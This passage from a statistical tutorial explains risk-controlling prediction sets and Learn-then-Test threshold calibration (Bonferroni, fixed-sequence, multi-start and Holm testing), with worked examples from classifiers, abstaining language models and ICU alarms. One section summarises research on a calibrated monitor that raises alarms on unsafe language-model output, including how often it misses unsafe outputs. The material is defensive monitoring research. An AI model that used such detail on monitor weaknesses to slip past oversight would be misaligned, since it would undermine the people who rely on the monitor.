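Bates and colleagues tested RCPS on five tasks. The largest used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave each class a random penalty between 0 and 1 for missing it, and took the probabilities from ResNet-152, a standard image classifier. With α = δ = 0.1, they calibrated on 30,000 images, tested on another 20,000, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The penalties averaged about 0.5, so if misses were spread evenly over the classes, a risk of 0.1 would mean missing the correct label about 20% of the time.

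The test on MS COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes with 80 object categories, used the share of missed labels as its loss. Each of the 1,000 random splits had 4,000 calibration images and 1,000 test images, again with α = δ = 0.1. Conformal prediction, run for comparison, produced larger sets because it aimed to include all of a photograph's labels 90% of the time, while RCPS needed to find only 90% of the labels on average.

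In both experiments, the researchers found that RCPS controlled the risk with set sizes they called reasonable. They reported the realised risks only as histograms over the splits. Both calibration sets were much larger than the 1,000 cases they suggest for a limit of 0.1, so the results are weak evidence of how RCPS performs on small samples. Their test on predicted protein structures had only 35 calibration cases, and they called the bounds with an exact guarantee "hopelessly conservative". They used the normal approximation instead, which nearly controlled the risk but has no guarantee at that size.

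### An alarm threshold for a language model

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of scan to a monitor that checks a language model's output as the model writes it. After each step, a separate verifier model estimates the probability that the output so far is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold λ. Calibration chooses λ to limit the false alarm risk, which is the probability of an alarm at any point in a safe output.

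Checking every step doesn't create a multiple testing problem, because the monitor raises an alarm on an output exactly when its lowest estimate is below λ. Each calibration output therefore contributes one number, and its loss is 1 if that number is below λ and 0 otherwise. Raising λ can only add alarms, so lower values are more cautious about false alarms, the reverse of the running example. The rule takes the largest λ whose upper bound on the risk is within the limit. False alarm risk covers only safe outputs, but unlike selective risk it stays monotone, because λ doesn't change which outputs are safe.

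The researchers used the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. Their rule doesn't require the more cautious thresholds to pass, but adding that requirement wouldn't change the selected threshold here, because the bound rises with the number of false alarms, which rises with λ. They justify the rule by the coverage of the bound at each threshold, but the guarantee for the selected threshold also depends on false alarm risk being monotone.

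One set of experiments monitored Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, of which they solved 90% and 26% respectively. Another set used conversations with harmful content from FineHarm and Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The team compared the calibrated threshold with two versions of e-valuator, a more complex monitor that trains a separate estimator for each step and raises an alarm once it has accumulated enough evidence.

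Across 10 runs per setting, the calibrated threshold kept false alarms within the limit on all datasets. One version of e-valuator exceeded limits of 0.05 and 0.10 with Mistral-7B. Ten runs are a weak test of a failure probability, because a procedure that broke the limit 20% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of no violations in ten independent runs.

On MATH, the calibrated threshold flagged wrong solutions after about half of the output, much earlier than e-valuator did. This delay is an average over the wrong solutions each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches harder cases may look slower. The number of unsafe outputs the threshold caught depended mainly on the verifier. It caught nearly all of them on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for the task, but less than 80% on the red-teaming data, where the verifier was Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety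 classifier. For Mistral-7B on MATH, the verifier was also replaced with the model's own word probabilities, which take almost no computation. At a false alarm limit of 0.3, the monitors then caught about half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% with the verifier. The guarantee on false alarms holds for any verifier, however poor, but it doesn't ensure that the monitor catches anything.

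A developer who cares more about missed detections can control those instead. The risk of a missed detection falls as λ rises, so the scan starts at the high end and takes the smallest λ that passes. In the MATH experiments, this also kept the risk within the limit but caused more false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, probably in part because Haiku gets few problems wrong. The scan can use only wrong solutions, and 1,000 labelled solutions would include only about 100 of them. For a limit of 0.10, even the exact binomial test would allow only 5 misses among those.

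Controlling both risks takes two scans, each at δ/2. The false alarm scan gives a highest allowed threshold and the missed detection scan gives a lowest one. Because both risks are monotone, every threshold between the two meets both limits with probability at least 1 − δ. If the lowest allowed threshold is above the highest, the calibration data do not support any threshold for both limits, and the developer needs a better verifier, more data or looser limits.

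## Learn then Test with Bonferroni correction

The proof for RCPS requires all the bad candidates to be on one side of a boundary. Learn then Test (LTT) doesn't require this, so it can certify good candidates even when there are bad ones on both sides of them.

### The procedure

"Learn" refers to training the model, which is complete before the procedure starts. "Test" refers to the following steps:

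1. Fix a finite grid Λ = {λ₁, …, λ_N} before looking at the calibration data.
2. Attach to each candidate the hypothesis H_j: R(λ_j) > α. Rejecting this hypothesis certifies the candidate.
3. Compute a p-value p_j for each hypothesis from the calibration data, using any valid test for a single candidate.
4. Apply a procedure that keeps the family-wise error rate (FWER) at or below δ. The candidates whose hypotheses it rejects form the certified set Λ̂. With the Bonferroni correction, Λ̂ contains every λ_j with p_j ≤ δ/N.
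5. Deploy any candidate in Λ̂. If Λ̂ is empty, deploy none.

Steps 3 and 4 are separate problems, so a developer can switch to a sharper p-value or a less conservative correction without changing the other step.

### Why the guarantee holds

The main theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues covers the whole certified set, not just the candidate that the developer deploys:

P(R(λ) ≤ α for every λ in Λ̂) ≥ 1 − δ.

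Farzaneh and Simeone write out the short proof. Let Λ₀ be the set of bad candidates, those with risk above α. This set depends on the population and the grid, but not on the calibration data. Every certified candidate has risk at most α exactly when Λ̂ and Λ₀ are disjoint. The FWER is the probability that they overlap, and step 4 keeps it at or below δ. An empty Λ̂ contains no bad candidate, so it counts as a success.

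If every candidate in Λ̂ is within the limit, the developer can pick any of them for any reason, and the chosen one will be too.

It remains to show that the Bonferroni correction controls the FWER:

P(p_j ≤ δ/N for some λ_j in Λ₀) ≤ Σ P(p_j ≤ δ/N) ≤ |Λ₀| · δ/N ≤ δ,

where the sum runs over the candidates in Λ₀. The first step is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the events overlap, the sum counts the overlap more than once, which only makes it larger. The bound therefore holds under any dependence between the p-values, which matters here because all of them come from the same calibration questions. The second step uses the definition of a p-value, and the third holds because at most N candidates are bad. If only 40 of 100 candidates are bad, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.4δ.

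### The running example with 100 thresholds

With 100 thresholds, each must pass its test at level 0.001, which raises the simple Hoeffding margin from 0.034 to 0.059. The empirical risk must therefore be below about 0.041. The other tests also become stricter, but by less.

| Test | Most wrong answers that pass, one candidate | Most wrong answers that pass, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 66 | 41 |
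| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 82 | 68 |
| Exact binomial | 87 | 71 |

The choice of test matters more than the Bonferroni correction. The exact test, corrected for 100 candidates, allows more errors than the simple Hoeffding test does for a single candidate.

In the invented results used for the RCPS scan, the model gave 52 wrong answers at threshold 0.80 and 84 at 0.70. Suppose it gave 71 at 0.74 and 75 at 0.73. With the exact test, LTT then certifies 0.74 and every higher threshold, so the developer would deploy 0.74. The RCPS scan reached 0.69 on the same data. With simple Hoeffding, the developer would have to use a threshold well above 0.80.

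Further candidates cost little. With a million candidates instead of 100, the exact test would still allow a little over 50 wrong answers.

### What the correction buys

The Bonferroni correction does not require the candidates to be ordered or the risk to have a particular shape. If the risk is lowest in the middle of the grid, as it is for the overlap between a predicted and a true outline, the developer tests the middle at the same significance level as the ends. A bad result for one candidate also does not affect the tests of the others. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of language models that answer medical questions or abstain, uses a Bonferroni-corrected grid for this reason. Only a few questions have the highest confidence scores, so one wrong answer among them would end a step-by-step scan before it reached thresholds that could pass.

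A candidate can also combine several parameters. In Farzaneh and Simeone's test on pictures of clothing, each of the 12 classifiers combined a number of input features (5, 20 or 80) with one of four settings for how strongly training penalises complex models. The Bonferroni correction depends only on the number of candidates, so the developer doesn't have to invent an order for these pairs. In one run with 10,000 calibration images, a risk limit of 0.2 and δ = 0.2, each classifier needed a p-value of at most 0.2/12, or about 0.017. The eight classifiers with 5 or 20 features had empirical risks just above 0.20 or near 0.30, and p-values of 1. The four with 80 features passed, with empirical risks of about 0.16 and p-values below 10⁻¹².

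The developer can choose any of the certified candidates, but the guarantee covers only the risk they tested. If they pick the candidate that answers the largest share of questions on the calibration set, that share is likely to slightly overestimate the share it will answer on new questions.

The developer can also choose the risk limit α after seeing the results, by computing an upper confidence bound for each candidate at level δ/N instead of a p-value. By the union bound, all N bounds then hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, as Gogulapati notes for image classifiers. Suppose the best of the 100 thresholds gives 80 wrong answers. None passes at 0.10, but the corrected bound for this threshold is about 0.110, and the developer can report that figure and decide whether it is good enough. The developer must still choose the failure probability δ in advance, because it is needed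 to compute the bounds.

### Several risks through the largest p-value

Suppose the developer also wants the model to decline at most half of all questions. Each threshold now has two limits to meet and a p-value for each, and the developer uses the larger p-value. Both p-values in the invented results below come from the exact test.

| Threshold | Wrong answers | p-value | Questions declined | p-value | Larger p-value | Certified at 0.001? |
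|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 52 | < 0.0001 | 460 | 0.006 | 0.006 | no |
| 0.74 | 71 | 0.0009 | 430 | < 0.0001 | 0.0009 | yes |
| 0.69 | 87 | 0.092 | 400 | < 0.0001 | 0.092 | no |

The largest p-value needs no correction for the number of risks. If a candidate is bad, meaning that it breaks at least one of its limits, then the p-value for a broken limit is at most u with probability at most u. The largest p-value is at least as large as that one, so it is also at most u with probability at most u. It is therefore a valid p-value for the hypothesis that the candidate breaks some limit, no matter how many risks there are or how they depend on one another.

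The correction for 100 thresholds is still needed, because each added candidate is another chance to certify a bad one by luck. Adding risks requires no further correction, because a candidate has to pass the test for every risk. This requirement reduces power, so a good candidate may fail if the evidence for just one of its risks is too weak.

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this to a system that finds objects in photographs, outlines them and names them. Its three parameters set how many objects to report, how large to make the outlines and how many labels to offer per object. The grid had 50 × 5 × 25 = 6,250 combinations. The risks concerned missed objects, poor overlap of the outlines and wrong labels, with limits of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. Over 1,000 random splits with 3,000 calibration images each, the Bonferroni version controlled all three risks. Among the certified combinations, they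 preferred small label sets first, then many detections, then good outlines. The label risk therefore ended up close to its limit, while the other two stayed well below theirs.

Angelopoulos and Bates's code for their classifier that flags unusual inputs contains a sign error. The two risks are false flags and miscoverage among the unflagged inputs. As with selective risk, the second can be written as an ordinary average if each flagged input counts as a loss of α, but both the formula and the code subtract α. Suppose α is 10%, the detector flags 5% of inputs, and the prediction sets miss the right label for 11% of the rest. The correct average is 0.1095, above the limit of 0.10, but the printed formula gives 0.0995. A developer who copies the code should change the sign.

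### Mistakes in building the grid

The most serious mistake is to shrink the grid after seeing the results. Suppose a developer tests 100 thresholds, keeps the ten with the lowest p-values and applies Bonferroni only to these, testing each at level 0.01 instead of 0.001. If all 100 candidates have a risk just above the limit and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one has a p-value of 0.01 or less can reach 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Any such candidate would be certified, although the developer accepted a failure probability of only 10%. Adding finer steps around a promising threshold causes a similar problem unless the developer planned them in advance and counted them in N.

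Choosing thresholds from the calibration scores, without using the labels, does less harm. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, took its 100 candidate thresholds from the quantiles of the calibration confidences. To check the effect, it repeated every certification with thresholds from a separate 10% or 20% of the questions. Some small certificates shrank or disappeared. On one dataset, a method lost a certificate that had covered 3.6% of answers, and another method's coverage fell from 6.8% to 2.7%. The original certificates weren't necessarily wrong, because the check also left fewer questions for testing. A developer can avoid losing test questions by setting the thresholds on unlabelled ones.

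*Unanimously Wrong* proves that a grid of this kind can be valid. The researchers fixed 20 coverage levels in advance, from 5% to 100% of questions, and used the calibration scores to set the threshold for each level. Given a threshold, the calibration questions that score above it are still a random sample of all questions that score above it, so the number of errors among them still follows a binomial distribution. The proof requires that the thresholds be set without using the labels.

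Developers can also undercount N, which should include everything they could have chosen differently after seeing the results. Gogulapati tested each of the 315 combinations of 5 scoring methods, 21 thresholds and 3 calibration set sizes at level 0.05/315. *Conformal Thinking* (2026), a study of how to limit the reasoning of language models, searches a grid that combines several scores with thresholds for each. Its appendix explains that a large grid makes lucky results more likely, but then adds the Hoeffding margin for a single fixed candidate. Replacing δ with δ/N in that margin would account for the search.

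A grid on the wrong scale wastes candidates. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that all scores from one detector of unusual images lay between 0.890 and 0.899, a range that contained only 9 of 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds. With Bonferroni, the developer would have to correct for all 1,000 candidates but would have only about 9 to choose from. The researchers rescaled the scores by hand, and they note that the rescaling could instead be chosen using the training data.

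The grid can also be too fine for the data, as *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) showed for heart alarms in intensive care. The system can suppress an alarm, keep it or leave it to a clinician. The risk is the share of suppressed alarms that were genuine, with a limit of 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The grid combined 59 thresholds for the estimated probability that an alarm is genuine with 15 for the reliability of the signal, giving 885 candidates. Even if none of the alarms it suppresses are genuine, a candidate must suppress at least 191 to pass the corrected exact test, compared with 138 for a grid of 59 candidates.

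When only part of the calibration data was used for certification, the full grid produced a certificate in 1 of 15 runs, and the 59 probability thresholds alone did so in 6. Choosing the grid on the other part of the data first raised the count to 8. When all the calibration data was used for certification, the full grid produced a certificate in 11 runs and the probability thresholds alone in 14. The runs share one dataset, so they are not independent, but the larger grid did worse in both comparisons. The reliability threshold hadn't improved the certified results anywhere on the grid, so the extra candidates only made the test stricter.

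### When nothing passes

If the certified set is empty, the developer should fall back on an option that needs no test, as with RCPS. Syed and Yasaei's fallback was to suppress no alarms.

The Bonferroni correction can certify no candidates even with a fair amount of data. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 5,000 calibration cases and δ = 0.1 to simulate a risk that fell and then rose along a grid of 1,000 candidates, with its lowest point below the limit. At a limit of 0.1, Bonferroni certified nothing, although some candidates had an empirical risk below the limit. At a limit of 0.2, it certified candidates up to 0.56 on the grid, while the empirical risk stayed below the limit up to 0.73.

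An empty set counts as a success in the theorem, so δ doesn't limit the share of certificates that are wrong. If all 100 thresholds in the running example exceed the risk limit, LTT certifies nothing in at least 90% of calibration sets, and any certificate it does issue is wrong. A developer who tries LTT on many poor models and keeps only the ones that pass could find that far more than 10% of those fail. Limiting failures across all the models would also require a correction for the number of models.

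### Neighbouring candidates and wasted error budget

Bonferroni is nearly exact when the bad candidates' p-values are independent. With 100 bad candidates that each have a 0.1% chance of passing, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, close to the allowed 10%. But the p-values at neighbouring thresholds are far from independent. In the running example, the model gave 87 wrong answers at threshold 0.69, and the same 87 plus four more at 0.68. The correlation between the two losses is about 0.98, so the second test adds almost no new chance of error, but Bonferroni still counts it as a full extra test.

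Much of the allowed failure probability can go unused. Suppose, as before, that 0.66 is the most cautious threshold that breaks the limit, with a true risk of 0.101. Lower thresholds give at least as many wrong answers, so LTT with the exact test certifies a bad threshold only if the model gives at most 71 wrong answers at 0.66. This happens in about 0.06% of calibration sets, which is more than 150 times less often than the 10% the developer accepted. The extra caution raises the chosen threshold from 0.69 to 0.74.

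For the same reason, Sesia and Svetnik call Bonferroni overly conservative for cut-offs used to enrol cancer patients. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) describes a similar loss when developers check at many confidence levels whether a model's predictions are as reliable as stated. Results at adjacent levels are almost perfectly correlated, and a single joint test of all levels is more powerful than separate corrected tests. Within LTT, a developer can reduce this loss by testing candidates in a fixed order or by passing the error budget from one candidate to the next.

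A developer can also avoid the correction by splitting the data, choosing a threshold on development data and testing only that one, at the full level δ, on the calibration set. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which uses the proof checker Lean to judge answers to mathematics problems, gives a guarantee both for this approach and for correcting for every threshold on the grid. In the running example, a developer could choose on 500 questions and test on the other 500. The chosen threshold would pass with an error rate of up to about 8%, compared with 7.1% for Bonferroni on all 1,000. But if that threshold fails, the developer has no second candidate to fall back on.

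### A forerunner from 2017

Four years before LTT, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, divided the failure probability among several thresholds in a similar way. Their algorithm chooses a confidence threshold for an image classifier so that the error rate among accepted images stays below a target. It sorts the m calibration images by confidence and runs a binary search that visits ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds. At each threshold, it computes an exact binomial bound on the error rate at level δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. If the bound is below the target, the search moves to a less cautious threshold, and otherwise to a more cautious one. For 1,000 images, this means 10 thresholds at level δ/10, a much milder correction than the δ/100 used for a grid of 100.

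They tested the algorithm with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they calibrated on about 5,000 images with a target error of 2%. The resulting classifier accepted 84.7% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong. They reported results for six or seven target errors for each dataset and model without correcting for the number of targets, though they noted that this correction would be easy to add.

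The proof has a gap. It applies the union bound to the visited thresholds as if they were fixed in advance, but whether the search goes up or down depends on the errors at earlier thresholds, and therefore on the labels. Without further argument, the union bound would have to include every threshold the search could reach. The gap may matter little in practice, because neighbouring thresholds share most of their errors, but correcting only for the visited thresholds doesn't by itself justify the guarantee.

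The algorithm also always returns a classifier and its bound. If the confidence scores rank the images badly, this bound can be far from the target, so the user has to check it before relying on the result.

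## Testing candidates in a fixed order

The Bonferroni correction gives every candidate the same share of the failure probability, including candidates the developer never expected to pass. But developers often know in advance which candidates are most likely to be safe. In the running example, raising the threshold never increases the number of wrong answers. In fixed-sequence testing, the developer uses this knowledge to order the candidates and can then test each one at the full level δ. Angelopoulos and colleagues include this method in LTT as an alternative to Bonferroni, and cite a 1991 paper by Peter Bauer on clinical trials as its source.

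### The procedure and its proof

1. Put the candidates in order before looking at the calibration data, usually with the one most likely to be safe first.
2. Compute the p-value of the first candidate. If it is at most δ, certify the candidate and move to the next one.
3. Stop at the first candidate whose p-value is above δ, and certify nothing after it, however good the later results look.
4. Deploy any of the certified candidates.

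To prove that this controls the family-wise error rate, let λ† be the first candidate in the order whose true risk exceeds α. If there is no such candidate, the procedure cannot certify a bad one. Otherwise, the certified candidates form an unbroken run from the start of the order. This run contains a bad candidate only if it contains λ†, because all the other bad candidates come later. Therefore

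P(some certified candidate has risk above α) ≤ P(p(λ†) ≤ δ) ≤ δ.

The candidate λ† depends on the population and the order, but not on the calibration data. Its p-value is therefore an ordinary p-value for one candidate fixed in advance. All the p-values come from the same calibration questions, but the proof uses only the one at λ†, so it holds however many p-values there are and however they depend on each other.

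The order must not depend on the calibration results. If a developer sorts the candidates by their number of calibration errors and tests them in that order, λ† is no longer fixed, and a bad candidate with a lucky result can move to the front. Any order chosen without these results is valid, though a poor one certifies few candidates. For families with several parameters, where no order is obvious, a developer can learn one from separate data.

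### How much of the failure probability it uses

The family-wise error rate of this procedure is at most the probability that λ† passes, because every earlier candidate must also pass before the procedure reaches λ†. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the two are equal, which is true if the earlier candidates pass whenever λ† does. This condition holds in the running example, where a higher threshold never gives more wrong answers.

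The error rate of fixed-order testing there is about 7.6%, compared with about 0.06% for Bonferroni. If the true risk of the first bad threshold were almost exactly 0.10, the rate would be about 9.2%. With a p-value that can take any value between 0 and 1, the error rate can reach δ exactly.

### The RCPS scan is the same procedure

On a grid, the RCPS scan starts with the most cautious candidate and selects the last one to pass before the first failure. Apart from ties, a bound below α is equivalent to a p-value of at most δ, so the scan is fixed-sequence testing with the candidates in decreasing order of λ.

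Bates and colleagues assume that the risk is monotone, but the proof above requires no assumption about its shape.

### What monotone risk is needed for

The scan that stops at the first failure is valid even if risk isn't monotone. Suppose five candidates, in order, have true risks of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.07 and 0.15, and the limit is 0.10. The third candidate passes in at most 10% of calibration sets. In the others, the scan stops there or earlier, so it certifies only safe candidates. Missing the fourth candidate, which is also safe, reduces power but doesn't break the guarantee. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* gives the same proof for its scan and notes that monotonicity matters only for interpretation and power.

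The argument also works when λ can take any value in an interval, if the risk is continuous and the most cautious setting has risk at most α. The proof by Bates and colleagues uses the smallest λ whose risk is at most α. If the risk is not monotone, some settings above that point may have risk greater than α, so the proof must instead use λ† = sup{λ : R(λ) > α}, above which no setting has risk greater than α.

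1. Every λ above λ† has a risk of at most α, and there are settings with risk above α arbitrarily close to λ†. By continuity, R(λ†) = α.
2. If the rule selects a λ̂ with risk above α, then λ̂ < λ†.
3. The rule selects λ̂ only if the bound is below α at every larger λ, including λ†. The bound at λ† is then below the true risk there, which happens with probability at most δ.

For a monotone risk, λ† is the same point that Bates and colleagues use. If the risk jumps, the infimum in their rule can be a setting that failed the test. This cannot happen on a finite grid, where the selected candidate is always one that passed.

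The rule of Bates and colleagues works without monotonicity and without a bound that holds for all λ at once. It picks a λ only if the bounds at that λ and at every larger λ are below α, and checking the larger values replaces monotonicity in the proof. Bates and colleagues remark that they would need a bound for all λ at once if monotonicity failed, but that applies to a rule that may pick any λ whose own bound is below α.

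Shortcuts that skip the check do need monotonicity, and monotone average risk is not enough. Suppose the risk never rises with λ, the thresholds from 0.51 upward are clearly safe, and all 50 thresholds from 0.50 down have a risk just above the limit. Suppose also that the errors of different candidates are independent and each bad candidate has a 10% chance of passing.

- The full scan certifies a bad candidate only if 0.50 passes, which happens 10% of the time.
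- A binary search starts in the middle of the grid and moves to a less cautious threshold after each pass and to a more cautious one after each failure. After passing 0.51, it can test six bad candidates, such as 0.25, 0.38, 0.44, 0.47, 0.49 and 0.50. At least one passes with probability 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.
- Taking the smallest λ that passes, without checking the larger ones, gives all 50 bad candidates a chance. At least one passes with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%.

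The shortcuts are safe if the loss is monotone in the threshold on every case and the bound never rises when the losses fall, which excludes empirical Bernstein. The loss is monotone when raising the threshold only makes the model decline more questions. If a threshold of 0.50 fails, every lower threshold has at least as many errors and fails too. All three methods then select the same threshold, and binary search finds it with about seven tests instead of up to 100.

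| What the developer wants to do | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Scan a grid in a fixed order and stop at the first failure | Nothing about the shape of the risk |
| Apply the RCPS rule to a continuous range of λ | Continuous risk, within the limit at the cautious end |
| Tighten the selected λ later without a new test | Monotone average risk |
| Use binary search, or take the smallest λ that passes | A loss that is monotone on every case, and a bound that never rises when losses fall |

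It is easy to write code that searches the full grid instead of stopping at the first failure. According to a note in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, an earlier version of the paper's pipeline did this. The published results use the corrected scan.

### Two ways a scan can stall

The main benefit of monotone risk is power. The safe candidates form a single block at the cautious end, so a scan that starts there reaches every safe candidate before any unsafe one. Without monotonicity, unsafe candidates can lie between the start and the candidates the developer wants.

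A fixed-order scan can miss a good threshold when the target is selective risk, the error rate among answered questions. Suppose a model answers 60 questions at threshold 0.95 and gets 9 wrong (15%), because a few questions lead it to a wrong answer with high confidence. At threshold 0.80 it answers 500 questions and gets 25 wrong (5%). With a risk limit of 0.10, a scan down from the highest threshold stops at 0.95 or earlier, so it never reaches 0.80. Bonferroni over 100 thresholds certifies 0.80, whose p-value is below 0.001. If the risk is lowest in the middle of the grid and above the limit at both ends, a scan from either end usually stops at its first test.

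A scan can also stop too early when every candidate is safe, because the most cautious thresholds accept too few answers to pass the test reliably. With a limit of 0.10 and δ = 0.10, a threshold with 22 accepted answers passes the exact test only if none of them is wrong. If its true error rate is 2%, it fails 36% of the time, and a scan that starts there stops at once. A threshold with 100 accepted answers at the same error rate passes about 98% of the time, because the test then allows up to 5 errors. Risks averaged over all questions don't have this problem, because every threshold is tested on all 1,000 of them.

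Leaving out the most cautious thresholds helps only if the minimum number of accepted cases is high enough. The scan in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* uses a minimum of 20, which is too low for its bounds. At a limit of 0.10, even a threshold with no errors needs 150 accepted cases to pass the study's Hoeffding bound, 71 to pass its empirical Bernstein bound and 49 to pass its betting test. A scan that starts with 30 accepted cases stops immediately under all three, whatever the results at lower thresholds. This may be why the study certified nothing in some configurations.

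Skipping thresholds by their number of accepted cases also leaves a small gap in the proof, because the first bad candidate the scan can reach then depends on the calibration scores. The study's proof treats the scores as fixed and the losses of the accepted cases as still identically distributed. But once the scores are fixed, each case has its own error rate, and a sample with unusually high scores will tend to have fewer errors than R(λ) implies. The effect is probably small, since the thresholds that might be skipped are close together and accept nearly the same cases. A developer can avoid it by choosing the starting threshold on separate unlabelled data, which also allows a start where enough cases will be accepted.

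A long scan can also lose power because every candidate before the one the developer wants must pass its test. If ten safe candidates each pass 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten pass only about 60% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their errors, so a finer grid of thresholds loses much less power than this.

### Several starting points

Multi-start testing makes stalling less likely by running several scans. The developer chooses L starting points in the order before looking at the calibration data, and scans forward from each one until the first failure. Each scan tests at level δ/L. The certified set contains every candidate that any scan certified.

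The proof combines the two earlier ones. A scan from one start certifies a bad candidate only if the first bad candidate on its path passes, which has probability at most δ/L. By the union bound, the probability that any of the L scans certifies a bad candidate is at most δ. The procedure is fixed-sequence testing when there is one start, and the Bonferroni correction when every candidate is a start, because each candidate then gets its own test at level δ/N.

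In the running example, the number of starts changes the exact test as follows.

| Starting points | Level of each test | Most wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed-sequence testing) | 0.10 | 87 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 78 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 75 |
| 100 (Bonferroni) | 0.001 | 71 |

When a single scan from the cautious end works, as it does here, extra starts only make the test stricter. With ten starts, the developer can still certify 0.73, where the model gave 75 wrong answers, but can no longer certify 0.69. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend several starts, for example 20 evenly spaced ones, when neighbouring p-values are highly correlated but nobody knows in advance where the risk is lowest.

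### Multi-start testing for a language model that abstains

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared multi-start testing with Bonferroni on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model. The questions came from PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The model stated its confidence in each answer but could also reply that it didn't know, in which case the researchers asked for its best guess and its confidence in that guess. Every question therefore had an answer and a confidence score, and the calibrated threshold determined which answers to show.

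They tried three prompts. The first told the model that it would gain a point for a right answer and lose one for a wrong answer. The second also offered 0.4 points for abstaining. The third, called I-CALM, added five principles to the second, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

The limits applied to the error rate among the answers shown, with δ = 0.05. The grid had 101 cut-offs for the model's stated uncertainty (1 minus its confidence), from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, so lower cut-offs are more cautious. The Bonferroni method tested each cut-off at a level of about 0.0005, while multi-start testing used ten starts, each at level 0.005. The researchers calibrated on 20% of the questions, about 2,850, and used the rest to measure the share of answers that would be shown at the selected cut-off.

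| Error limit | Prompt | Answers shown, Bonferroni | Answers shown, ten starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Points for right and wrong answers | 19.7% | 23.2% |
| 20% | Also points for abstaining | 25.2% | 27.0% |
| 20% | Also principles (I-CALM) | 16% | none |
| 30% | Points for right and wrong answers | 43% | 44% |
| 30% | Also points for abstaining | 44% | 45% |
| 30% | Also principles (I-CALM) | 43% | 43% |
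| 40% | Points for right and wrong answers | 60% | 62% |
| 40% | Also points for abstaining | 61% | 63% |
| 40% | Also principles (I-CALM) | 58% | 58% |

At a limit of 10%, neither method certified a threshold. Whenever a method did certify one, the error rate among the answers shown was below the limit on the remaining 80% of questions. Ten starts gave the largest gain, 3.5 percentage points more answers, at the 20% limit with the simplest prompt. At looser limits, the gains were two points or less.

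With the I-CALM prompt and a 20% limit, multi-start testing did worse than Bonferroni. Zong and colleagues write that it "still" rejects all answers, but in their own results Bonferroni certified a cut-off of 0.06, which accepted 16% of answers with a 14% error rate. A cut-off that passes at level 0.0005 also passes at 0.005, so the multi-start scans can't have tested 0.06. Either no scan started at or below it, or every scan that did stopped before reaching it. If the ten starts were evenly spaced, they were about ten steps apart, so at most one was at or below 0.06. The most cautious cut-offs accept the fewest answers, so a scan that starts there can easily stop early. Placing more starts among the low cut-offs would have helped, provided the researchers chose them in advance.

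These results come from a single random split. Where the methods differ by only a point or two, another calibration set could change which one shows more answers. The guarantee covers each prompt separately, so a developer who uses these results to pick a prompt should use δ/3 for each.

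## Moving the error budget and learning the order

Fixed-sequence testing needs a good order, while the Bonferroni correction works without one but leaves most of the failure probability δ unused when the candidates are similar. Some procedures recover part of this loss by treating δ as an error budget, dividing it among the candidates, and reusing the share of any candidate that passes. Others do so by learning an order from part of the calibration data.

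### Holm's procedure

Once a candidate has passed its test, it no longer needs its share of the budget, and the remaining candidates can divide that share. Sture Holm's procedure, from 1979, does this as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with δ/N, the next with δ/(N − 1), the next with δ/(N − 2), and so on. The last is compared with δ.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its level, and certify every candidate before it.

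The following table shows an invented case with four candidates and δ = 0.10.

| Candidate | p-value | Bonferroni level | Certified? | Holm level | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.012 | 0.025 | yes | 0.025 | yes |
| B | 0.030 | 0.025 | no | 0.033 | yes |
| C | 0.045 | 0.025 | no | 0.050 | yes |
| D | 0.200 | 0.025 | no | 0.100 | no |

Unlike fixed-sequence testing, Holm's procedure can take its order from the calibration results, because its levels are strict enough. Suppose m of the N candidates are bad and the procedure certifies at least one of them. When it certifies its first bad candidate, the earlier ones are all good, so there are at most N − m of them and the current level is at most δ/m. At least one bad candidate therefore has a p-value of at most δ/m. By the union bound, this has probability at most m · δ/m = δ, however the p-values depend on one another.

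Holm's procedure certifies at least as many candidates as Bonferroni, because its first level is the same and its later levels are higher. But if no p-value is below δ/N, both procedures certify nothing. When only one or two candidates pass, the level hardly changes. With 100 candidates and δ = 0.10, it rises from 0.00100 to 0.00102 after two candidates are certified.

In the running example, Bonferroni with the exact test certified the 27 thresholds from 1.00 down to 0.74. Holm's procedure then tests 0.73 at level 0.10/73, or 0.00137, which allows 72 wrong answers instead of the 71 allowed by Bonferroni. The model gave 75, so Holm's procedure also stops at 0.74. Holm's procedure helps most when there are few candidates and most of them are good.

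The developer can choose the risk limit after seeing the results with Bonferroni but not with Holm, because Holm's levels depend on which candidates passed at a particular limit.

### Sequential graphical testing

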